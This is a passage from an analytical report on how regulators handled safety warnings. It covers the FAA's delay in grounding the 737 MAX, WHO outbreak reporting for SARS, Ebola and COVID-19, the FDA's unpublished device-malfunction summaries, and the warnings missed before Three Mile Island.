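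According to the inspector general's 2020 report, the FAA was still learning about MCAS after the Lion Air crash because it had left final approval of the system to Boeing. The agency's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the crash, and until then some had never seen a full account of how it worked.

### Three days in March

The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March. China's regulator was the first to ground the MAX, on 11 March. By the end of 12 March, regulators in Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Oman, Mongolia, Britain, France, Germany and Ireland had also acted, and airlines in several other countries had stopped flying it. Canada followed on the morning of 13 March, a few hours before the United States.

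On 11 March the FAA notified foreign regulators that the aircraft could keep flying and that the agency had no data from which to draw conclusions about the new crash. The next evening its acting administrator, Dan Elwell, said there was "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other country had supplied data to justify doing so.

Some FAA engineers recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because the two crashes looked alike, according to a 2023 inspector general's report described in 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. Officials in Washington and Seattle decided against it. The FAA had received preliminary flight data on 11 March but could not easily compare it with the more detailed Lion Air records, according to Airliner Watch (2023). Early reports of how the pilots had configured the aircraft also suggested that MCAS might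 not be involved.

On the morning of 13 March Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part from the wing flaps in its retracted position, and MCAS works only when the flaps are up. Bahrami told Elwell that the FAA had to ground the fleet, which it did at 3 p.m. The FAA told FlightGlobal that another TARAM, completed on 12 March, had supported the decision.

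The FAA was waiting for proof that the crashes had the same cause, while foreign regulators acted on the resemblance. The FAA's own estimate gave it a reason to act sooner. If 99 crews in 100 could recover, the chance of a second MCAS crash between the directive and 10 March was only about 1%. The new crash might have been bad luck or an unrelated accident, but it was much easier to explain if the estimate was wrong. Foreign regulators could not make this argument because they did not have the estimate.

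The 2023 report found that the FAA had followed its own risk process after the accidents, according to HSToday. But the inspector general called the procedure for grounding aircraft "outdated", Walsh reported, and found that the guidance had not changed for more than a decade and that the agency lacked measurable data on human factors. He made seven recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all.

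## Outbreak reports to the World Health Organization: SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, cannot compel a government to act, whereas the FAA can ground an aircraft and a bank supervisor can close a bank. WHO also relies on governments for case counts, laboratory results and access to patients. Its strongest tool is a public alarm, which can cause the country at the centre of an outbreak to lose its tourists and much of its trade. Governments therefore have a reason to report late, and WHO has a reason to avoid upsetting those that do report.

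The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, are meant to manage this problem. WHO's members rewrote them in 2005 with the delayed reporting of SARS in mind.

### SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new pneumonia that killed about one patient in ten, appeared in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. Under Chinese rules an outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry chose to announce it. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, experts marked their late January 2003 report on the disease top secret, and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available at the provincial health department.

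News of the outbreak still reached outsiders. On 10 February an American doctor wrote to ProMED, an email service where specialists share and check disease reports. He had heard secondhand from a teachers' chat room that hospitals in Guangzhou had closed and people were dying, and asked whether anyone knew more. The next day China reported 305 cases and five deaths. Later that month a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

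Beijing continued to hide its own cases. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that the capital's military hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted for the whole city. WHO's team in Beijing then said publicly that the city probably had 100 to 200 cases, while the official figure was 37. On 20 April the government raised the figure to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. SARS infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774.

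The International Health Regulations in force during the SARS outbreak did not require China to report the disease, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They also gave WHO no clear right to act on newspaper reports or emails. WHO publicly pressed China and advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong without explicit power to do either. The 2005 version of the regulations gave WHO legal authority for much of what it had done.

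### What governments must report, and what WHO may repeat

A government now has to assess a health event against four criteria: whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the event meets any two, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a single case is enough to require notification. The 24 hours start at the assessment, not the first case, so a government that is slow to assess an event also delays its deadline.

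WHO may also use reports from unofficial sources. Under the text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), WHO must first ask the government concerned to confirm such a report, and the government has 24 hours to reply. If the government turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other governments.

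Article 11 restricts what WHO may do with a government's own report. The agency normally sends other governments, in confidence, whatever they need to protect themselves. But unless the reporting government agrees, it may not make that report generally available to them until one of several conditions holds:

- WHO has declared an international emergency, or has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries.
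- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the country lacks the means to carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international measures.

WHO must also consult the government before sharing anything. Even after it has shared a report with other governments, it may publish the report only if other information about the same event is already public and people need an authoritative account. So unless WHO declares an emergency or the government consents, someone else has to make the event public first. American bank supervisors have more freedom, because they may publish what they know when their work requires it.

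WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a joint response. The director-general consults the government concerned, which can object but has no veto, and takes advice from a committee of outside experts. A declaration comes with non-binding recommendations that lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. It does not release any money by itself. According to PBS's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency*, declarations are meant to spur donors and governments into action, and the results have been mixed.

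WHO's members amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. WHO's *International Health Regulations* lists the new text as applying to 182 of the 196 countries. The United States and a few others rejected it, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries. Under the new text, a government "should", rather than "may", consult WHO about an event that it cannot yet assess, and WHO "should" share information when a government refuses help and the risk justifies it. The amendments also created a higher category, the pandemic emergency, but left Article 11's conditions for sharing and publishing information almost unchanged.

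### Ebola in 2014

The Ebola outbreak in West Africa was public almost from the day it was identified. Guinea announced it on 22 March 2014, after a laboratory in Europe confirmed the virus, but WHO's own opinion of how bad the outbreak was stayed private.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), a medical charity, already had teams there. As MSF's *Pushed to the Limit and Beyond* (2015) recounts, its specialists were used to outbreaks in remote villages, where they could set up in one place and contain the virus. This time people were carrying it across three countries, and a case had turned up in Guinea's capital, Conakry, 650 km from the first cluster. On 31 March MSF called the outbreak "unprecedented". The next day WHO's chief spokesman in Geneva disagreed, and asked on Twitter whether people wanted to disrupt a region's economy over 130 suspected and confirmed cases.

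WHO's own specialists were writing to one another in much the same terms as MSF. *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, published by CBS News, carries the account of the Associated Press (AP), which obtained their emails and memos. A memo of 25 March to WHO's Africa director listed the danger signs, including dying health workers and reports of infection in neighbouring countries. In mid-April an Ebola expert in the Africa office wrote to Geneva under the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT", and a colleague called for a drastic change of course.

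On 4 June a WHO scientist told Sylvie Briand, who ran the agency's epidemics department, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. She replied that other diplomatic means might work better for now. Six days later Briand, her superior and others warned the director-general, Margaret Chan, that a declaration, or even a committee meeting to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". On 21 June MSF said that the epidemic was out of control. Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, 65 days after the staff's proposal reached Geneva. By then nearly 1,000 people had died, and the death toll passed 10,000 the following spring.

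Governments in the region were also holding back figures. Guinea's health ministry gave WHO only laboratory-confirmed cases. WHO's expert on the ground thought this was meant to reassure foreigners who worked in the mines. Sierra Leone told WHO to report only laboratory-confirmed deaths. Its health ministry and the hospital's partners also refused to give MSF the lists of people patients might have infected, so MSF's teams had to start from scratch.

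But secrecy does not explain all of the delay. In March MSF had passed on reports of cases that seemed to come from Sierra Leone. The organisations investigating them found no Ebola, and the country confirmed its first case only on 26 May. MSF had little reason to doubt the negative results and sent its staff elsewhere. By the time it opened a treatment centre in the worst-hit district, cases were widespread.

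The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts appointed by WHO to review its performance, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the Ebola emergency. Warnings from experienced staff had either not reached senior leaders or not convinced them, and the panel thought there had been a hope of managing the crisis "by good diplomacy". It attributed the delay to poor data, fear of challenging governments, worry about their economies, and criticism of WHO's 2009 swine flu emergency declaration, which many people had thought excessive.

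WHO denied that politics had played a part, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. CTV News also reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had activated its emergency centre on 9 July, a month before the declaration. Briand defended the delay, telling the AP that a declaration was "sort of a death warrant" for a developing country. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, said that people had reacted to the declaration by restricting travel instead of sending help.

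The United States promised up to 3,000 troops and more than a dozen field hospitals, and Britain, France, China and Cuba sent or pledged help. More than 40 countries also imposed restrictions that WHO had not recommended, which made it harder to get staff and supplies into the affected countries. Liberia's experience supports Briand's worry. Its government was open about its cases that summer, but few outsiders responded to its appeals, and some Liberians accused it of inventing the epidemic to attract aid.

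The panel proposed an intermediate level of alert, because WHO could only declare a full emergency or nothing. WHO (2015) referred that idea to a review committee, but the 2024 amendments added a level above the emergency rather than below it. The panel also proposed an insurance scheme to compensate countries for the economic cost of reporting. This would make governments less reluctant to report, roughly as the promise of no punishment does for pilots who report to NASA.

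### The first weeks of COVID-19

After SARS, China built an online system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention in Beijing, so that local officials could not conceal bad news. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began seeing patients with an unexplained pneumonia. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept the cases out of the system. The system worked technically, but the people responsible for entering cases still answered to local superiors.

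By 27 December a commercial laboratory, Vision Medicals, had pieced together most of the genome of a virus resembling SARS, and it alerted Wuhan officials. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two internal notices about the pneumonia. Both leaked online within hours. The New York Times found that the national health authorities first learned of the outbreak from these leaks. ProMED's editors posted a request for information that night. Taiwan, which is not a member of WHO, began inspecting flights from Wuhan the next day. Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues in a private chat.

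On 31 December the Wuhan commission published a statement on its website, where WHO's Beijing office found it. WHO's software for scanning public sources flagged the ProMED post. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received details of 44 cases on 3 January.

The next delay was in releasing the genome, which laboratories abroad needed to identify the virus. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an AP investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reconstructs the events from interviews, internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings. A team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the full sequence by 2 January. The National Health Commission, China's health ministry, issued a confidential notice forbidding laboratories to publish without permission. The commission later said it wanted to prevent an accidental release of the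 virus and have four state laboratories check one another's results.

By 5 January two more government laboratories had the sequence, and so did Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai. Zhang warned the commission that the virus was probably infectious. The Chinese CDC raised its internal emergency level but had no authority to tell the public. In Thailand, scientists found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan and had nothing to compare it with. Zhang's team published the sequence on 11 January without official approval. The next day, state laboratories published theirs and the Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". Thailand confirmed its case on 13 January, two days after Zhang's team published the sequence.

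The worst gap between private belief and public statement came in mid-January 2020. *China Confronts COVID-19*, a collection of AP investigations (Kang, 2021), showed that China's leaders secretly concluded they were probably facing a pandemic and ordered preparations while playing down the danger. The head of the National Health Commission briefed provincial officials in a confidential teleconference on 14 January. On the same day, WHO posted a message saying that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of transmission between people. The public learned on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

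According to later Chinese data cited by the AP, the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January. At that rate it doubled about every four days, so it would have roughly tripled in the six days between the teleconference and the announcement. An earlier warning would not have prevented all of that growth, but people in Wuhan could have worn masks, avoided crowds and stayed at home in the days before the Lunar New Year holiday. Unlike SVB's depositors or passengers on the MAX, they could have protected themselves with little sacrifice and without making anyone else worse off.

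WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and did not recommend a declaration. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, then travelled to Beijing, and he declared an emergency on 30 January.

At the request of WHO's members, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response held an inquiry, led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. In an interim report in January 2021, the panel said that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020. In its main report, in May 2021, it concluded that WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020, and that the procedures for notification and declaration were too slow for a virus that spread through the air. It also blamed governments elsewhere, many of which did little in February 2020, after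 the declaration. It recommended letting WHO publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice.

China's foreign ministry responded to the interim report by saying that China had been the first country to sound the alarm, had acted decisively on incomplete information, and had reduced infections and deaths by locking down Wuhan. Some of this is fair, since China shared information within weeks, compared with months during SARS in 2003, and the lockdown of 23 January was drastic. Many other governments then wasted more time than China had. But the ministry did not address the mid-January teleconference, when officials already had the information that the public lacked.

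### How leaks moved officials

In four cases from the two Chinese outbreaks, an official step closely followed an unofficial disclosure.

| Unofficial disclosure | Official step | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2003: question on ProMED about Guangzhou | China reports 305 cases | 1 day |
| 8 April 2003: Time magazine publishes Jiang's account | Beijing raises its count from 37 to 339 | 12 days |
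| 30 December 2019: Wuhan's internal notices leak | Wuhan publishes a statement | 1 day |
| 11 January 2020: Zhang's team publishes the genome | State laboratories publish theirs | 1 day |

Timing alone doesn't prove that the leak caused the disclosure, and Chinese officials may already have been preparing an announcement in February 2003. The genome is the clearest case, because three laboratories had held it for about a week and released it only after it had become public. The list also includes only rumours that turned out to be true. WHO follows some 800 outbreaks a year and declares very few emergencies, so anyone who treated each alarming post as the start of a pandemic would nearly always be wrong. ProMED is useful partly because its editors ask specialists whether a report is plausible and label it as unconfirmed if they don't know.

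MSF's warnings in 2014 were public and came from people treating the patients, yet they had much less effect on WHO than the leaks in China did. Those leaks contained specific evidence that officials could not easily deny, such as an officially stamped notice or a genetic sequence. MSF was mostly offering a judgement about known facts, and WHO could answer with a different judgement. The emails from WHO's own staff would have been harder to dismiss, but they became public a year later.

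Open-source monitoring can also fail because of management decisions. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a government service that scans news in many languages, had picked up early signs of SARS. In 2020 The Globe and Mail reported that managers had begun to require senior approval for the network's international alerts, and that the network had stopped issuing them in May 2019. Its analysts continued to scan the news after the alerts stopped.

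### The case for quiet diplomacy

WHO has a stronger argument for discretion than most bank supervisors do. It has no right to enter a country, and a government that feels humiliated can stop cooperating. In January 2020, China was telling WHO very little even though WHO was being polite. WHO's representative in China, Gauden Galea, complained in a private meeting that the authorities were giving it information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. In public, WHO thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately". The AP interprets this praise as most likely an attempt to coax out more information.

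It's hard to know what the praise achieved. China let an international team in during February, but it might have done so anyway. The harm is easier to see, since governments that relied on WHO couldn't tell that its own staff thought China's information was inadequate. Discretion can justify WHO in saying nothing about a government's conduct, but not in praising promptness that its officials knew was missing, or in contradicting MSF in 2014 when its own experts were sending similar warnings. WHO could have stayed silent on both points and probably kept the same access.

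In 2003 WHO was much blunter. It advised travellers to avoid parts of China and publicly doubted Beijing's figures, and within weeks China had opened up. Jiang's disclosure and the spread of the disease to other countries also put pressure on China, so this is weak evidence that bluntness works, but it does suggest that public criticism need not end cooperation. Quiet persuasion did not clearly work in Guinea either. WHO sent Briand there in June 2014 to ask for more openness, and the visit coincided with a public quarrel over WHO's figures.

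Briand's economic argument is harder to answer because other governments, not WHO, harm the reporting country's economy by closing their borders. Keeping an outbreak quiet protects that country for a few weeks, but the restrictions still come later, when the epidemic is larger.

### A faster declaration

In 2026 WHO acted much faster on an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A laboratory confirmed the virus on 15 May, and Tedros declared an emergency two days later, the first time a director-general had done so before convening the expert committee, according to WHO (2026). In 2014 WHO declared an emergency 139 days after Guinea announced its outbreak. Even so, WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in the 2026 epidemic by 17 November.

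This doesn't show that the declaration was useless, because the virus was Bundibugyo, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment, and it was spreading in a mining region at war. But it does weaken the claim that an earlier declaration alone would have stopped the 2014 epidemic. Clark, whose panel published a report on the viral disease mpox in October 2026, argues that a declaration is already a sign of failure (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*). She wants governments to invest in local people who can spot and report outbreaks.

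In Congo, the delay came before anyone told WHO. The first case that investigators later identified was a health worker who fell ill around 24 April, and WHO received an alert about an unknown illness on 5 May. According to WHO (2026), the provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola kit, and all came back negative. The national laboratory in Kinshasa then found the virus. Genetic analysis suggests that the outbreak began as early as February. According to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026), the Red Cross found that fear had been widespread in the district of Mongbwalu after a series of deaths, and traced it back to 30 March, five weeks before WHO received the alert.

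## The US device regulator's unpublished malfunction reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, did not need manufacturers' consent to publish their reports of product failures, whereas WHO usually cannot publish a government's outbreak report without that government's consent. The FDA put most of the manufacturers' reports in a public database, but from 1997 to 2019 it also accepted millions in a summary form that it left out of the database.

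The database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), has records going back to 1993. As *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains, each report describes an incident in which a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file these reports, and doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. Doctors and engineers search MAUDE to find out whether others have had the same problem with a device.

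NASA promises pilots confidentiality because it needs them to volunteer their mistakes. The FDA did not need to make device makers the same promise, since the law already required them to report, but it received too many reports.

### An exemption for familiar problems

In the 1990s about 15 FDA staff reviewed thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Larry Kessler, who ran the office responsible, called the work "mind-numbing" in Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. He responded by letting manufacturers report familiar problems in bulk. His memo of 31 July 1997, the FDA's *Summary Reporting Approval for Adverse Events*, covered 12 kinds of device, including breast implants, urinary catheters and mechanical heart valves. Manufacturers who accepted could replace most individual reports with a quarterly table. According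 to MD+DI's *Some Manufacturers to Replace MDRs with Summary Reports* (1997), the change would remove up to 27,000 individual reports a year.

Under the memo, manufacturers still had to file full reports of most deaths, of fires and explosions, of single events that seriously injured several people, and of anything they considered unusual. The FDA could demand a full report of any event in a table, or revoke the exemption. From October 1999 each event had its own line, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2000). The line listed the model, the date the manufacturer learned of the event, whether it was a death, injury or malfunction, and codes for what went wrong, but included no written account.

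Surgical staplers joined the programme in January 2001, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events*. These devices cut tissue inside the body and seal the edges with rows of staples. If one fails on a large blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. Since 1988 the FDA had kept them in class I, its lowest-risk category, along with tongue depressors. Kaiser Health News reported that Covidien, a large stapler maker now owned by Medtronic, later said in court that the FDA had invited it to file summaries. Ethicon, the other main manufacturer, said it had not used the exemption.

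The programme itself was public. The FDA published its guidance online, and The Gray Sheet's *CDRH To Start New Year By Expanding Alternative Summary Reporting* told the industry that staplers would be added next. In 2004 an FDA official, Lori Brown, wrote in a surgical journal that manufacturers had filed more than 5,100 stapler reports in the first 28 months. Even so, few people knew about it. Robert Califf, an FDA deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told Kaiser Health News that he had never heard of the programme. The device specialists at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on equipment safety, had not heard of it either.

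The agency later created other exemptions with even less notice. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that had prompted many lawsuits, could file one public report and send the FDA a spreadsheet of up to 1,175 alleged injuries. Makers of some heart devices could do the same with deaths recorded in medical registries. One filing covered 297 deaths.

### Eighty-four reports and ten thousand

Kaiser Health News published its investigation on 7 March 2019. According to FDA figures for 2016, manufacturers publicly reported 84 stapler injuries and malfunctions but filed nearly 10,000 malfunctions through the unpublished summaries.

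A surgeon who looked up staplers in MAUDE would have seen fewer than one in a hundred of that year's reports. The public totals were 18 in 2011 and 79 in 2018, which suggested fewer than two failures a week nationwide. A surgeon whose stapler jammed would naturally have concluded that it was a freak event or their own fault. Douglas Kwazneski searched the database after a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, and said "there was nothing". He then surveyed leading surgeons and published the results in 2013. More than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

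The public record also made it hard to compare manufacturers. Medtronic's malfunctions went into the unpublished summaries and Ethicon's did not, so a surgeon choosing between them would have seen a much larger share of Ethicon's failures. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said that sales representatives could show doctors only the public reports.

But the comparison of 84 with 10,000 exaggerates how much the exemption hid. MAUDE has separate codes for staplers and for the staples they fire, and manufacturers filed most stapler problems under staples. Medtronic alone filed about 1,000 public reports on staples in 2015. The FDA found more than 41,000 individual reports under the two codes between January 2011 and March 2018, or about 5,700 a year (*General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers*, 2019). A surgeon who knew to search both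 codes would have learned that malfunctions were common and sometimes fatal.

### The recount

The day after the story appeared, the FDA wrote to health care providers about surgical staplers. It advised surgeons to match the staple size to the tissue and to consider alternatives when tissue was swollen or prone to bleeding, and it explained how to handle a malfunction. Surgeons could act on this public alarm at their next operation. The FDA also acknowledged in the letter that it had received many more malfunction reports as summaries, and it published a full count in May.

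| FDA count | Period | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019, individual reports | January 2011 to March 2018 | 366 | over 9,000 | over 32,000 | over 41,000 |
| May 2019, with summaries | 2011 to 2018 | 412 | 11,181 | 98,404 | 109,997 |

The May figures appear in full in ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*. More than 56,000 of the malfunctions came from the summaries, according to Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. Deaths rose from 366 to 412, but the second count covers nine more months, and the rules barred manufacturers from putting stapler deaths in the summaries. The extra deaths, and probably most of the extra injuries, are therefore later cases. The exemption concealed how often staplers failed, but reports of deaths had always been in MAUDE.

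The FDA had collected summary reports on surgical staplers for 18 years when the story appeared, and it took its main public steps within the next 15 weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July 1997 | FDA offers summary reporting for 12 kinds of device |
| January 2001 | Staplers join the programme |
| July 2017 | Medtronic stops using its stapler exemption |
| February 2019 | Staplers lose their eligibility |
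| 7 March 2019 | Kaiser Health News publishes its investigation |
| 8 March 2019 | FDA writes to health care providers |
| 24 April 2019 | FDA proposes stricter regulation of staplers |
| 30 May 2019 | Expert panel unanimously backs the proposal |
| 21 June 2019 | FDA formally ends the programme and posts its data |
| 8 October 2021 | Stricter regulation takes effect |

In June Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, announced in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that he had revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions. The agency released reports from 1999 to 2019. Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million separate incidents, of which 2.4 million involved blood glucose meters, 2.1 million dental implants, nearly half a million breast implants, and more than 66,000 staplers.

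The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) moved staplers for internal use into class II. Manufacturers now have to submit them for review before sale, test them on the thickest and thinnest tissue they are meant for, and check that surgeons can use them correctly by following the labelling. Some panel members thought the draft warnings interfered with surgeons' judgement, so the FDA narrowed its advice against stapling large blood vessels to cover only the aorta. Medtronic and Johnson & Johnson, which owns Ethicon, supported the change, according to MedTech Dive.

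### Well known to whom?

Shuren defended the programme on much the same grounds as the 1997 memo, saying that the events were well known, that the labelling often mentioned them, and that summaries left reviewers more time for new dangers. Summaries did save time. Manufacturers filed 481,000 summary reports in 2017, and spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 45 full-time reviewers. Kessler also expected a table to make a sudden rise in a familiar problem easier to spot.

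But the FDA could have saved that time and still published the tables. In 2017 it began requiring manufacturers to file a public "companion" report with each summary, stating the total number of events. Bank supervisors argue that publication would make banks less open. The FDA did not make this argument about device makers, though they might be more willing to report a borderline malfunction if the report stayed confidential. The agency also already had the power to punish companies that failed to report.

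Most surgeons had some idea that staplers could malfunction, but they didn't know how many failures there had been and had no way to tell which manufacturer's staplers failed most. Up to 73% of surgeons in surveys the FDA reviewed had experienced a misfire or malfunction themselves, according to MedTech Dive. ECRI had also named staplers among its top ten technology hazards in 2010 and 2017.

A well-known malfunction can still happen too often to be acceptable. Jack Mitchell of the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit group, was surprised that the FDA had not reclassified staplers much earlier, because it alone had the additional 56,000 reports. No rule required the agency to review periodically whether staplers still belonged in the programme.

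The agency's checks on the summaries were also loose. Kaiser Health News found 176 deaths in the released data. About two-thirds involved older heart valves, which the rules allowed in the summaries. Manufacturers appeared to have corrected only eight of the other 59 in later summaries. The FDA replied that these deaths were 0.001% of all the reports and that it routinely queried manufacturers about them. But it had justified the exemption partly on the grounds that deaths would be kept out of it.

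### What the exposure does not prove

Ten thousand stapler malfunctions in a year may be many or few, depending on the number of operations. The FDA reviewed 30 clinical studies and found that staplers malfunctioned in a median of 1.8% of patients, with a range of 0% to 19.2%. At 1.8%, 10,000 malfunctions would come from about 560,000 operations. About three-quarters of the malfunctions in the studies had no major consequences for the patient. Stitching by hand can cause similar complications, and the reports cannot show which method is safer. Glucose meters account for the most released reports partly because people with diabetes use them several times a day.

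The number of reports also depends on the filing rules. After Medtronic's exemption ended, its public reports on staples rose from about 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. Reports under the FDA's stapler code rose similarly, from 50 in 2022 to 1,126 in 2024. Staplers are unlikely to have become 20 times as likely to fail in two years, so manufacturers have probably changed how they file.

Publicity was not the only pressure on the FDA, which had revoked most exemptions in 2017 and said it was already reviewing stapler reports when the story appeared. That is credible, since staff could hardly have counted 41,000 reports so quickly. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, had also criticized summary reporting of breast implant injuries in a November 2018 series on implants. But Kaiser Health News had been requesting records since September 2018, so its questions may have influenced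 the decision to drop staplers in February.

The evidence that publicity made a difference is strongest for the release of the files. The government had refused to speed up the newsroom's requests and estimated that one of them would take 22 months. According to California Healthline, FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb called for the release of all the data after the story ran. The agency posted it in June.

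The FDA did not need the unpublished reports to regulate staplers more strictly. By law, it can reclassify a device only on publicly available evidence, and its April proposal relied on individual reports, recalls and published studies. The agency could not have cited the summaries while they were private, but it could have made much the same case years earlier from MAUDE. The investigation seems to have made the agency act sooner on evidence it already had, much as bank regulators issued enforcement orders sooner once the orders were public.

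Summary reporting continues in a more open form. In 2018 the FDA created the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, which covers more than 5,600 types of device and excludes deaths and serious injuries. The summaries appear in MAUDE, but a single entry can cover many malfunctions, so counting entries understates the number of malfunctions. Manufacturers can still ask for individual exemptions from the reporting rules, according to RAPS's *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting*.

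## Nuclear plant warnings before Three Mile Island and the private ratings that followed

The FDA kept many device malfunctions out of its public database. In the most famous missed warning in nuclear power, the main obstacle was poor communication rather than secrecy. The regulator had a public report of the near miss, and several engineers understood it, but nobody told the people who ran similar reactors.

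Davis-Besse in Ohio and Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania both used reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox. In these plants, water carries heat away from the fuel, and high pressure stops it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure, with a relief valve that opens if the pressure rises too far. On 24 September 1977 the valve at Davis-Besse opened and stuck. As water escaped and the pressure fell, emergency pumps began to inject more. But the low pressure also let water boil elsewhere, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer, raising the level on its gauge. Operators had learned that a high level meant too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply while the reactor was losing water.

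The reactor was running at only 9% of full power. After about 20 minutes, the operators realized what was wrong and closed a backup valve. The plant suffered no serious damage.

### Eighteen months of memos

The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, traced what happened to an earlier warning. On 1 November 1977 Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, proposed telling customers when it was safe to stop the emergency pumps. A colleague replied that operators at the Davis-Besse plant had responded correctly given their training, which was true, but the training itself was the problem.

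Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, then took up the case. In a memo of 9 February 1978, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), he described "a serious concern" and called it mandatory to keep the water flowing at full rate until it could make up for the reactor's heat. He warned that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the fuel. The department that dealt with customers worried that pumps left running would fill the whole system and force water out through the valves. In August 1978 it asked another department to settle the question, which was still open when the accident happened.

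The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, had its own warning from James Creswell, an inspector who had studied Davis-Besse. He wanted the agency to alert the licensing boards, which hear applications for new plants. An April 1979 news report in the archive Papers Past quoted an NRC spokeswoman as saying that "other people didn't see it that way". Creswell bypassed his superiors and met two NRC commissioners on 22 March 1979.

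Six days later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor, which was running at 97% power. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators saw the pressurizer filling and cut back the emergency water, as operators at Davis-Besse had done. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and the Kemeny Commission expected the radiation to have negligible effects on health.

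In early April the NRC told owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep the emergency pumps running until the coolant was well below its boiling point. Dunn had asked for much the same rule 14 months earlier. Mattson (1979), in the internal NRC memo *Safety Concerns*, divided seven of Creswell's concerns among three staff groups and asked for answers by 15 June.

Both warnings were collected and interpreted, but escalation failed. At Babcock & Wilcox, the people who understood the danger could not write to customers, and those who could had a technical objection that nobody felt obliged to resolve. Creswell's proposal was aimed at the boards, so even if his superiors had accepted it, the warning might not have reached operators in time. The Kemeny Commission also found that the NRC had no systematic way to search plants' reports for problems that other plants might share, the same gap the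 FAA had with its radar records. Only nine Babcock & Wilcox reactors were in operation, so a letter to their control rooms would have been enough and would not have frightened anyone.

### The industry's own inspectors

The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later recounted that the Kemeny Commission had concluded that complying with regulations was not enough and had recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Membership was voluntary, but every company with an operating reactor joined. INPO collects malfunction reports from all of them and circulates the lessons, which nobody had done with the Davis-Besse event.

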